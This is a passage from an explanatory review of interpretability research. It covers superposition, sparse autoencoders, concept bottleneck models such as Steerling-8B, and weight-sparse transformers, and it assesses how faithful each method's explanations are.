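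Their account offers another reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to shared non-robust features. In the toy task, attacks built for one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the input features were independent. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions. So two networks could share a weakness because the same data led them to store ordinary features in the same overlapping way.

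Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's brittleness depends on the pattern in the data and the changes an adversary may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that it depends on how the network stores the feature, so one network might store a feature robustly while another stores the same feature in a direction that interferes with the decision.

### What robust training does to the features

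If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure based on entropy. They ran a sparse autoencoder on a layer, calculated each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation, and computed the number of *effective features*,

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions each have 25% of the activation, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with superposition calculated directly from the weights.

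Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two in networks that separated only two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in networks that separated ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers.

Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the result for ResNet-18s on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues expect a hard task to use up a network's spare capacity and force it to shed features. The studies also measure different things, one the error of an autoencoder and the other how evenly the network uses the directions. Bereska and colleagues warn that their figure is useful for comparing networks but isn't a literal count.

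Some of their networks became more robust while superposition increased, which makes it harder to argue that robust networks are readable because their features overlap less. They didn't measure interpretability, but they suggest that robust training may instead replace uninterpretable shortcuts with features closer to human perception. This is roughly what Ilyas and colleagues would expect.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, again explains the effect through non-robust features, and argues that adversarial training makes a network drop them, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weak features stood in for non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity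 levels tested, while standard training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

The set-up made this perfect match likely. The adversary could change an input by a length of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so the adversary could easily erase or fake it. The network also had to rebuild a list rather than predict labels, so the weak features weren't "useful but brittle" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Elimadi acknowledges that the construction is an approximation and that real networks remain to be tested.

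The two explanations of adversarial examples have different implications for interpreting a network that has already been trained. If adversarial examples come mostly from interference between ordinary features, a good enough decomposition could separate what looks like noise into recognisable features. If the network also stores separate non-robust features, the decomposition will find those too, and someone will still have to work out what they are. Ilyas and colleagues' remedy, robust training, would then have a clear advantage because it removes the features that are hard to name.

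Neither account alone settles whether an explanation can be interpretable. A separate non-robust feature may have a simple name, like the camera's stripes in the earlier example. A list of a hundred traces may be too long to reason with, even if a person can recognise each one. The list also includes facts such as "wheels overlap slightly with snouts", which describe how this network stores its features rather than anything in the photograph.

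### Small parts of visible patterns

Non-robust features might also respond to small parts of things people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a non-robust feature may respond to the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to the shape of the whole dog. A perturbation that imitates the texture looks meaningless, but in real photographs the texture appears on the nose. They contrast such features with ones that respond to dataset artefacts unconnected to anything a person would recognise.

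They looked for the fragments by combining the relabelling and rebuilding experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained classifiers on perturbed photographs with wrong labels, either random or swapped by a fixed rule, and tested them on photographs rebuilt with a robust network. A classifier that had learned only isolated artefacts should do no better than chance on the rebuilt photographs, because the rebuilding is meant to leave only robust features useful. For the table, they rebuilt the photographs with a network trained against changes of length 0.5.

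| Wrong labels in training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | Nine ImageNet groups, ordinary | Nine ImageNet groups, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Swapped by a fixed rule | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

All the classifiers beat chance on the rebuilt photographs, so Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. However, the margin over chance was only about four points with swapped labels on CIFAR-10, and about one point for one of the other rebuilt sets.

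The test also assumes that the rebuilt photographs contain no useful non-robust patterns, which is doubtful. A robust network still makes many mistakes under attack, so it must use some patterns that an adversary can change. Li and colleagues' retest also suggests that the rebuilt photographs contain such patterns. These could account for some of the accuracy above chance.

Still, the proposal is reasonable, and it would weaken the inference that brittle features are incomprehensible. Someone might explain that the network detects a certain texture on dogs' noses and illustrate this with real noses instead of perturbations. Springer and colleagues show that some brittle features may be related to visible ones, but they didn't ask people to interpret any features, so they don't show that people can understand them.

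### How a sparse autoencoder works

All of this is useful for explanation only if someone can actually find the features. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activations h, a list of n numbers, and turns them into a longer list z in which most entries are zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, h′ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

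‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions at low strength. Some versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z. Researchers produce a post-hoc explanation of what a direction means by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the real ones, and the explanation leaves out the difference. Researchers usually report the *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for always guessing the average. Even when this value is high, the missing part may matter more to the network's decision than its size suggests.

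Suppose the two features of the classifier described earlier were the activations of a layer, and the two classes were equally common. Feature 1 would have a total variance of 2, including the difference between the classes, and feature 2 would have a variance of 0.05. An autoencoder that reconstructed feature 1 perfectly and ignored feature 2 would explain 98% of the variance but omit the feature that supplies 80% of the average score. Because squared error gives more weight to features that vary more, an autoencoder could hide a feature that varies little but strongly affects the output, much as a smoothness penalty can.

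This may happen less in practice than in the example. A deep network can amplify a faint pattern in the pixels so that it is no longer faint in the later layers. Researchers have to check whether it does, for example by running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations and comparing the outputs for both ordinary and perturbed photographs.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the directions that autoencoders find are the network's real features. They began with artificial activations whose features they had chosen, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct numbers of total and active directions.

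When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers observe in practice, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

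So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. TopK's success shows that this failure is avoidable, but a user who checked only the explained variance wouldn't detect it. The bias towards common features is a particular concern when explaining individual decisions, because the decision about an unusual photograph may depend on a rare feature.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they restricted. In one version, they fixed the directions dᵢ at random values. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at or above 0.8. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each direction. The activations came from language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, where each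 autoencoder had 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 dimensions.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single directions match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The handicapped autoencoders did almost as well on every test. Their interpretability scores are the most troubling result for post-hoc explanation, because they suggest that directions can look meaningful even when training hardly determined them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, descriptions of such directions may be plausible without being faithful. Adebayo and colleagues raised a similar worry when they tested heat maps on randomised networks.

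A defender of autoencoders could fairly reply that the handicapped versions were not really random, because each had some trainable parts. The version with partly movable directions matched the fully trained one on interpretability, and it had more freedom than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. A direction can keep that cosine with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is large enough that the direction could have learned a real feature. This reply doesn't cover the versions with completely fixed parts.

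Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the tests doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they don't rule out that some autoencoders do find them. They also cite earlier evidence of problems, including work in which the features changed considerably with the autoencoder's random starting weights. If two autoencoders give different lists of features for the same layer, at most one can be the list of the network's features, although both might help predict its behaviour.

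The result also affects the evidence about superposition. Gorton and Lewis used an autoencoder's error as a sign of how much the features overlap, and Bereska and colleagues calculated their measure from an autoencoder's output. If random directions rebuild activations nearly as well as learned ones, a low error may be weak evidence about the true features. However, Gorton and Lewis used TopK autoencoders, the kind that did best on the artificial data, for their main comparison.

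### Rebuilding the output from concepts

Sparse autoencoders belong to a family of methods that explain predictions with *concepts*, which are directions in a network's activations that people can associate with something like a wheel or a beak. Many of these methods find the directions automatically and give each one an importance score for each class. They then explain the network's prediction for a photograph by listing the concepts the photograph activates and their importance.

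One can test such an explanation by changing a concept and watching the output. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) measures faithfulness by how much the output changes when a tiny amount of a concept is added to the hidden activations or the concept is removed completely. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja object to tests based on removal because nobody knows how to delete one concept without disturbing others. The altered activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces, so the validity problem arises inside the network too.

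They propose to test whether the explanation is enough to work out the network's answer. Their measure, SURF, takes the concepts at the last layer, multiplies each concept's activation cₖ by its importance αᵢₖ for class i, and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cₖ

It then compares these scores with the network's own across all the classes. One comparison averages the absolute errors in the scores. The other converts both sets of scores into probabilities and computes

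½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

which is the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja chose a plain sum because a reader has to do the same calculation in their head. If it takes another neural network to get from the concepts to the answer, the reader still doesn't know how the network reached it.

They checked SURF on explanations whose quality they knew. For the perfect explanation, which consisted of the last layer's own weights, the misplaced probability was 0. It rose to 0.862 with random importance scores, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. Two older measures failed this check. One ignores the importance scores, so randomising them made no difference. The other trains a small network to translate concepts into answers, and it scored the entirely random explanation much better than the perfect one. This result, like the one from autoencoders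 with random parts, shows how much a trained component can extract from meaningless directions.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects, using five concepts per class. Lower values are better in the first two numeric columns.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Mean error in the scores | Misplaced probability | Same top class as the network |
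|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Main patterns of variation | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | Non-negative parts that add up to the activations | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | The same, repeated to find smaller parts | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | Directions that preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | The same, with automatically outlined objects | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
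| Sparse autoencoder | A few active directions out of many | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Several methods almost always reproduce the network's top class but get much of the rest of its output wrong. CRAFT matches the top class for 90.6% of photographs, yet it misplaces about as much probability as a random explanation does. A user who checked only the top class would badly overestimate how faithful the explanation is.

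Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, including the sparse autoencoder. That conclusion depends on how much error one accepts. The autoencoder's average error of 0.195 is far from perfect but also far below the 0.883 of a random explanation, and it found the right label 99.2% of the time. On a different task, guessing ages from photographs of faces, its explanations differed from the network's output by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO, the only other method Kumar and Ahuja could apply here.

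Adding concepts did not reliably help. The autoencoder's errors fell at first and then fluctuated, and four of the other methods barely improved or got worse. Only MCD and HU-MCD kept improving before levelling off. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE also keep a remainder that accounts for whatever the concepts miss. Kumar and Ahuja describe this remainder as uninterpretable and impossible to show to a user. This looks very much like the choice that Ilyas and colleagues described, although nobody has shown that the remainder consists of non-robust features. It could also come from poor methods or from allowing only five concepts.

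SURF covers only the last layer, where the network's calculation is a weighted sum. A perfect score there would not show how the pixels activated the "beak" concept, which a faint texture might have triggered. Kumar and Ahuja ran the comparison on unaltered test photographs. This avoids the problems with removal, but it can't show whether the explanation still holds after a tiny perturbation. In the two-feature example, the explanation that named only feature 1 failed under such a perturbation.

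## Training networks so that their explanations are part of the computation

A post-hoc explanation is calculated separately from the prediction it explains, so someone has to check that the two match. If a network instead computes its prediction from the explanation, they match by design, at least for the last step. Several research groups have built such networks. Each design guarantees something different and leaves something else to test.

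### Predicting through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first scores the input on each of a fixed set of named concepts, and the second predicts the label from those scores alone. In the original version, from 2020, the second part is a weighted sum. Training penalises errors in both the concept scores and the predicted label, so it needs concept labels as well as ordinary ones.

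For example, suppose a network computes the log-odds of dog against cat as

3 · snout + 1 · floppy ears − 3 · slit pupils

and gives a photograph the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-odds are 2.9, which is a probability of about 95%, and the snout contributes 2.7 of that. Setting the snout score to zero would lower the log-odds by exactly 2.7. Nobody has to estimate anything, and the explanation agrees perfectly with any change to the concept scores.

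But the guarantee covers only the computation from the concept scores to the output. An ordinary deep network computes the scores from the pixels, and it may use the same non-robust features as any other network. If it does, an adversary could alter the photograph invisibly so that the snout score falls to 0.1 and the slit pupils score rises to 0.9. The log-odds then drop to −1.9, and the network outputs "cat". The explanation is correct that the slit pupils score decided the output, but the dog in the photograph has round pupils.

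A score can also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing this variable, but "sports" would only partly describe the change. Training can cause leakage because the final error falls when the scores carry useful information that none of the concepts covers. One remedy is to train the second part on the true concept labels instead of the first part's scores, so it never learns to use the extra information.

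### Linear for one photograph at a time

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that people label concepts subjectively and inconsistently. They would rather explain predictions with features whose meaning is clear, such as pixels. They also require that the network compute the explanation first and then derive the prediction from it in one simple step. Their *pointwise-interpretable networks*, or PiNets, compute

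y = a + Σ π_d(x) · z_d, with the sum over all features d

Here z_d is a feature the designer chooses, such as the value of one pixel, and π_d(x) is a coefficient a deep network computes from the whole photograph. Each photograph therefore gets its own linear model, and the coefficients form a heat map. Lobet and Chiaromonte report that in image classification, PiNets detected the relevant pixels about as well as Grad-CAM, without losing accuracy.

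*B-cos networks* reach a similar form by changing every layer. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. A B-cos unit has weights of length one and computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) · (w · x)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 2, a unit whose weights are at 60° to its input gives half the ordinary output. Units respond strongly only when their weights resemble their input, so training favours weights that look like parts of the images. For any one photograph, the cosine factors are just numbers, and all the layers multiply out to a single linear map, W(x)x. Lobet and Chiaromonte don't think this is enough, because the linear form appears only when someone rewrites the network's formula. The network never multiplies these coefficients by the pixels as its last step.

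The linear form is less demanding than it looks. Anyone can write any function f in this way after training, by choosing

π_d(x) = f(x) · x_d / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

The products π_d(x) · x_d then add up to f(x) for every photograph that isn't completely black. The coefficients are a scaled copy of the photograph, so they would make a convincing heat map for any network. An ordinary ReLU network without constant terms also has a linear form, since its output equals its input gradient multiplied by its input. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the coefficients show how the network decides.

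A coefficient can also depend on inputs in ways the explanation doesn't show. Suppose a classifier computes a · b, where a and b are the colours of the two lamps from the earlier example, +1 for red and −1 for green. A PiNet could do this by giving lamp a the coefficient b and lamp b the coefficient 0. When both lamps are red, the explanation attributes the whole score of 1 to lamp a and none to lamp b. But if lamp b turns green, the score changes to −1. The explanation therefore fails the agreement test, even though it is the last step of the computation.

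Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise this gap and treat alignment with the computation as only one of four requirements for a faithful explanation. They discuss a photograph of a cat beside a litter box. A network could use the litter box to decide how much weight to give the cat's pixels, while giving the box itself no weight. Their robustness requirement rules out heat maps that rely heavily on such context. One way to check this is to multiply the photograph by its heat map, run the network again, and see whether the map stays the same, although the multiplied photograph may be unlike anything in the training data.

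PiNets can also learn from a few examples in which people have marked the right pixels. This makes the maps match the object better, but it can't by itself stop the network from using the litter box to compute the coefficients.

### Making absence a familiar input

These designs don't make tests that remove part of the input any more reliable. The validity condition still requires training on inputs with parts removed. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned a language model on such inputs, and Guide Labs includes them from the beginning of training.

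Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so their training text has no missing words. A *masked diffusion* model learns to restore a random share of the words in a passage after a special marker has replaced them. The marker comes to stand for "no information here". We can then measure an input word's effect on an output's score by subtracting the score with the marker in the word's place from the score with the word present. Both inputs resemble the model's training data.

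Masking a word measures what it adds to its context, which isn't always what people want to know. In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower in Paris, masking either "Eiffel Tower" or "Paris" may barely affect a prediction about France, because the other still implies France. Both then get low scores, even if masking them together would change the prediction greatly. Masked training prepares the network for inputs with missing words, but it can't make the words' effects independent.

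Guide Labs' own heat maps over words use integrated gradients, with the marker as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues trained the model on only the two ends of the path from the marker to the real word, though they describe the path as passing through states on which they trained it. The inputs in between are blends, such as 40% of the marker's list of numbers and 60% of the word's, which masking never produces. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing a single word can avoid this problem by masking that word and running the model again.

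### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs combined masked training with a concept bottleneck in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that came out in 2026. Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable*, for a stated kind of explanation, if its training procedure makes it meet five conditions. Two of them are agreement and validity. The other three are:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
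- *Interpretation*: each variable has a description that tells people accurately what it encodes.
- *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest openly.

Just before a language model picks a word, it holds a list of activations h. The score of each possible word y is the weighted sum h · W_y, where W_y is that word's list of weights. Steerling-8B splits the activations into three parts,

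h = k + u + ε

where k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual. Every word's score splits in the same way:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

A reader can see, for instance, that the concept "academic publishing" added 1.5 points to the score of the word "journal". The model has about 33,700 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned without labels. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one word.

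The split is exact only because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave over. Anyone could split a standard network's activations the same way after training, even using random directions instead of concepts, and the parts would still add up. It is harder to make the concepts account for most of the prediction and to make sure they are named correctly. To do this, Guide Labs randomly drops part of the residual during training, penalises errors in the concept scores, and often feeds in the correct concept labels instead of the model's predicted ones.

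The design's roughly 135,000 concept directions share a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they have to overlap, although Madsen and colleagues also write that the design sidesteps superposition because every concept has its own direction. Unlike the overlaps in a standard network, these are known and anyone can calculate them, but they still cause side effects when someone edits the model. In one of Guide Labs' examples, subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints", and the team had to add a rule that blocks such increases.

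### Names for 33,000 concepts

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one with a pipeline called Atlas.

1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form descriptions, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. The team removed about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained.
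3. The team trained a smaller network to recognise the concepts in any passage, and used it to label about 11 billion passages for Steerling-8B's training.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs ran a two-phase study with people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words most overrepresented in its passages, ranking each word w for concept c by P(w | c) / P(w). In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists for 100 concepts and tried to name the concepts. They judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept, 27% were borderline, and 17% were incoherent.

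In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well several candidate names fitted each list, without knowing who or what had written the names.

| Candidate name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Name from Atlas | 3.98 |
| Name that another participant had written | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

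The names from Atlas were clearly better than the decoys, and somewhat better than the participants' own. This is good evidence that the names are not just fluent inventions. However, the list of concepts existed before Steerling-8B did, so this evidence can't show that the model's internal variables match the names.

Two further links connect the names to the model. The first is the labelling of the training text. A language model rated how well the assigned concepts fit passages held out from the labeller's training, and they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. Many of the labels that Steerling-8B learned from were therefore only loosely related to the text.

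The second link is between the name and the direction that the model learned for it. Guide Labs looked up the words whose scores each direction raises most, and a language model rated how well they fit the name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The judge in both tests was the same model that had tagged the passages and named the concepts, although in a small check of the earlier stages, people gave slightly higher ratings than it did. The second test also covers only the words that a concept promotes. The inputs that switch the concept on might be quite different from what the name suggests.

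### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures coverage by the *concept contribution*,

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

averaged over predictions. It was 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning and 0.893 after it, so the residual seems to carry only about a tenth of the prediction.

This figure includes the unnamed concepts, though. If the named concepts contribute 1 point to a word's score, the unnamed ones 7.76 and the residual 1.24, the concept contribution is 0.876, but only a tenth of the score comes from concepts that people named before training. Studying and naming the other concepts after training would be post-hoc explanation, with all the difficulties that sparse autoencoders have. The figure can also mislead because it uses absolute values. If the named concepts add 5 points, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds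 1, the concept contribution is 0.91, although the concepts cancel out and the entire score comes from the residual.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller version of the model, which necessarily raised concept contribution to 1. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the model's accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. They kept the residual. Nobody can interpret it, but it was useful, like the remainder in some concept-based explanations of image networks, though a better list of concepts might shrink it.

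Guide Labs also measured the average error in predicting which concepts a passage contains, which was 0.002. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage; in the test of the labeller, each passage had about eight. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have an average error of about 0.002, so this result is very little evidence that the model detects the right concepts.

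Leakage is a concern here too. During most of the training, the correct labels replaced the model's own concept scores at least half the time, which limits how much extra information the scores can usefully carry. Guide Labs reduced these replacements to zero in a later stage, because there are no labels when people use the model. From then on, training for word prediction could push the scores to carry more of this information. The company measures whether the named and unnamed parts overlap, but that measurement can't detect a "sports" score that also encodes gender.

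Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that inherent interpretability, as they define it, doesn't extend to every neuron. Ordinary layers compute the concept scores, so an explanation can correctly show that "academic publishing" raised the score of "journal" without showing why the model detected academic publishing. The model's word-level explanations may help with this, but they have the limits of integrated gradients.

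### Scaling and the cost in capability

To test the common assumption that an interpretable model has to be weaker, Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion language models of many sizes, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module's share of the weights shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

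For every tenfold increase in computation, error fell by about 13% in the ordinary models and about 15% in those with the concept module. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the smallest models being at a disadvantage, since they consist mostly of concepts. They conclude that the module raises error by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. This seems reasonable within the range they tested, but they didn't train an 8-billion-weight model without the module, so its effect on error at that size is unknown. Steerling-8B's error was 2.72, a little worse than the 2.61 they had forecast from the small models.

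They compare Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size that used between 2 and 16 times as much computation.

| Version | Steerling-8B, average score | Other models, average score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 11% |
| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 26% |

The claim that Steerling-8B performs "within approximately 10%" of other models fits the base model. The gap is much larger after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, though the two rows use different benchmarks. The average also obscures large differences between subjects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the base model scored 46.4 and LLaMA 3 8B scored 65.4. Overall, the base model did better than the two weakest base models it was compared with, LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

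This comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their training data, their computation and, in most cases, their basic type. Some of the shortfall came from ordinary mistakes. Madsen and colleagues found that they had hidden too many words late in the main training run and had included too little mathematics and code. A later stage of training repaired much of the damage.

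The more surprising claim is that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four of Guide Labs' measures improved with scale in the small models, and the forecasts for Steerling-8B were mostly close. For example, the forecast concept contribution was 0.915, and the actual figure was 0.876. Forecasts of the overlap between named and unnamed parts, where lower is better, were less consistent. One method gave 2.16 and another 0.62. The actual overlap was 1.55, and it rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Improvement on these measures is only modest evidence that people would understand the larger models better, because the concept contribution counts unnamed concepts and the average error in detecting concepts is almost uninformative.

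All of these results come from the company that built Steerling-8B. It has released the model and the tools for explaining and editing the model's outputs, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Sparse weights and small circuits

Researchers can also make a network easier to follow by removing connections instead of naming concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to be zero. Each unit then takes input from only a few others, so a person can trace how a signal passes through the network.

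The researchers looked for *circuits*, small parts of a network that can do a task on their own. For each of a set of simple tasks, they pruned the network to the smallest part that still worked and counted its connections. They did this for a sparse model and a dense one that predicted text about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient for a task, but the original network might do the task in another way. The researchers therefore also removed only the circuit from the original network. Performance fell severely, which suggests that the circuits were also necessary. Both tests alter the network's internal state in ways that its training may not have included, which raises the validity problem again. But the tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that the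 original network uses these circuits.

The researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections. Smaller circuits are easier to read but reproduce the behaviour less exactly, so sparse training improves the trade-off between faithfulness and readability but does not remove it. The result also supports the earlier point about length, because a dense network has circuits for these tasks too, but their description is 16 times as long and may be too long to reason with.

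A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights have a meaning that people can state. In a dense network, one weight may belong to many circuits and do something different in each. The paper compares a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and examines Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, and a sparse model trained on computer code. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. The share of nonzero weights is more informative than the share of all weights, because the paper counts zeros as trivially interpretable.

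Sparsity reduces what a network of a given size can do. The follow-up paper describes the sparse models as retaining "some" ability to model language. The circuit comparison avoids this problem by using sparse and dense models of similar ability, but the sparse model then needs many more units to make up for its missing connections. Ordinary chips save little time when zero weights are scattered, so the sparse model also takes more computing time to run. The tasks were also simple, so it is unclear how large the circuits for more complicated behaviour would be.

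People can trace a circuit in a sparse network all the way back to the input, whereas an explanation from a concept bottleneck starts at the bottleneck layer. The objection about uninterpretable early layers therefore doesn't apply to sparse networks. However, their units aren't labeled, so someone still has to work out what each one does, and can get it wrong. Training a network to have sparse weights makes post-hoc explanation easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

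None of this directly tests the original claim about non-robust features. Words can't be changed by 1% the way pixels can, and neither Steerling-8B nor the sparse models had to explain an invisibly altered image.

### Changing a network that is already trained

Madsen and colleagues argue that interpretability constraints work best when applied from the start of training, while the network's internal representations are forming, and that adding them during fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees. Their scaling experiments don't test this, because they compare models with and without the concept module rather than models that received it early or late.

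One of their own results suggests that late changes can help. A network with named directions should respond when someone adds a direction to its activations, but after its main training run, Steerling-8B often didn't. Some of the less common concepts, roughly a third of the total, never became active however strongly the researchers steered. When steering did work, the text got worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering had a combined score of 1.02 for expressing the concept and writing well, compared with 1.16 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues explain that training had never included such additions, so the concept module was native to the computation but the intervention wasn't valid.

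They then trained the model on these additions in four short phases totaling about 1.6 billion words and word fragments, roughly 0.1% of its training data. In a controlled comparison of two shorter runs, including these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving the quality of the text. Benchmark scores hardly changed. A small amount of training late in the process made this kind of intervention work better, although the model already had its concept module by then.

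Other methods, such as conversion to B-cos form, start from a network trained in the standard way. A B-cos unit with B = 1 is an ordinary unit whose weights have length one, so researchers can remove the trained network's constant terms, raise B, and train it further. The converted network has the linear form W(x)x for each photograph x, with the same limits as a network that had this form from the beginning. The coefficients W(x) depend on the whole photograph, so they may not predict how the output changes when part of the photograph changes.

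*Verifiability tuning*, which Bhalla and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a small set of features in each input that should be enough for the prediction and hides the others. It then adjusts the network until it gives the partly hidden input the same answer that the original network gave the whole input. Anyone can then check an explanation by hiding everything it leaves out, and the check is fair because training has included such inputs. This meets the validity condition with much less effort than training a new network, but it doesn't ensure that people will recognise the features that remain. Features can be sufficient for a network's answer without being recognisable, as with the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found.

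The OpenAI researchers describe a method that stays closer to the original network. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with *bridges*, which are linear maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They train for text prediction to still work when some layers come from the dense model and others from the sparse one. This encourages the two models to correspond at each layer, not only in their final outputs. If the method works well enough, a circuit in the sparse model could help explain what the dense model does at the corresponding layer.

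These methods weaken the claim that a network has to be trained for interpretability from the start. They do much less to weaken the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only some change to the training. Conversion and verifiability tuning both change the weights, so they explain the new network rather than the original. The bridged sparse model is a surrogate, and researchers would have to test how far its circuits hold for the dense model.

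As with robust training, a tuned network is enough for a hospital that is willing to replace its classifier, but not for a doctor who has to explain one of the old classifier's decisions. Getting the same answer from the tuned network would not show that its explanation applies to the old classifier, because two networks can agree on nearly every ordinary scan and still rely on different faint patterns. To check, someone would have to make small changes to the scan and compare how both networks respond, which is the same kind of test that any post-hoc explanation needs.

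## Whether interpretable explanations help people predict a network's behaviour

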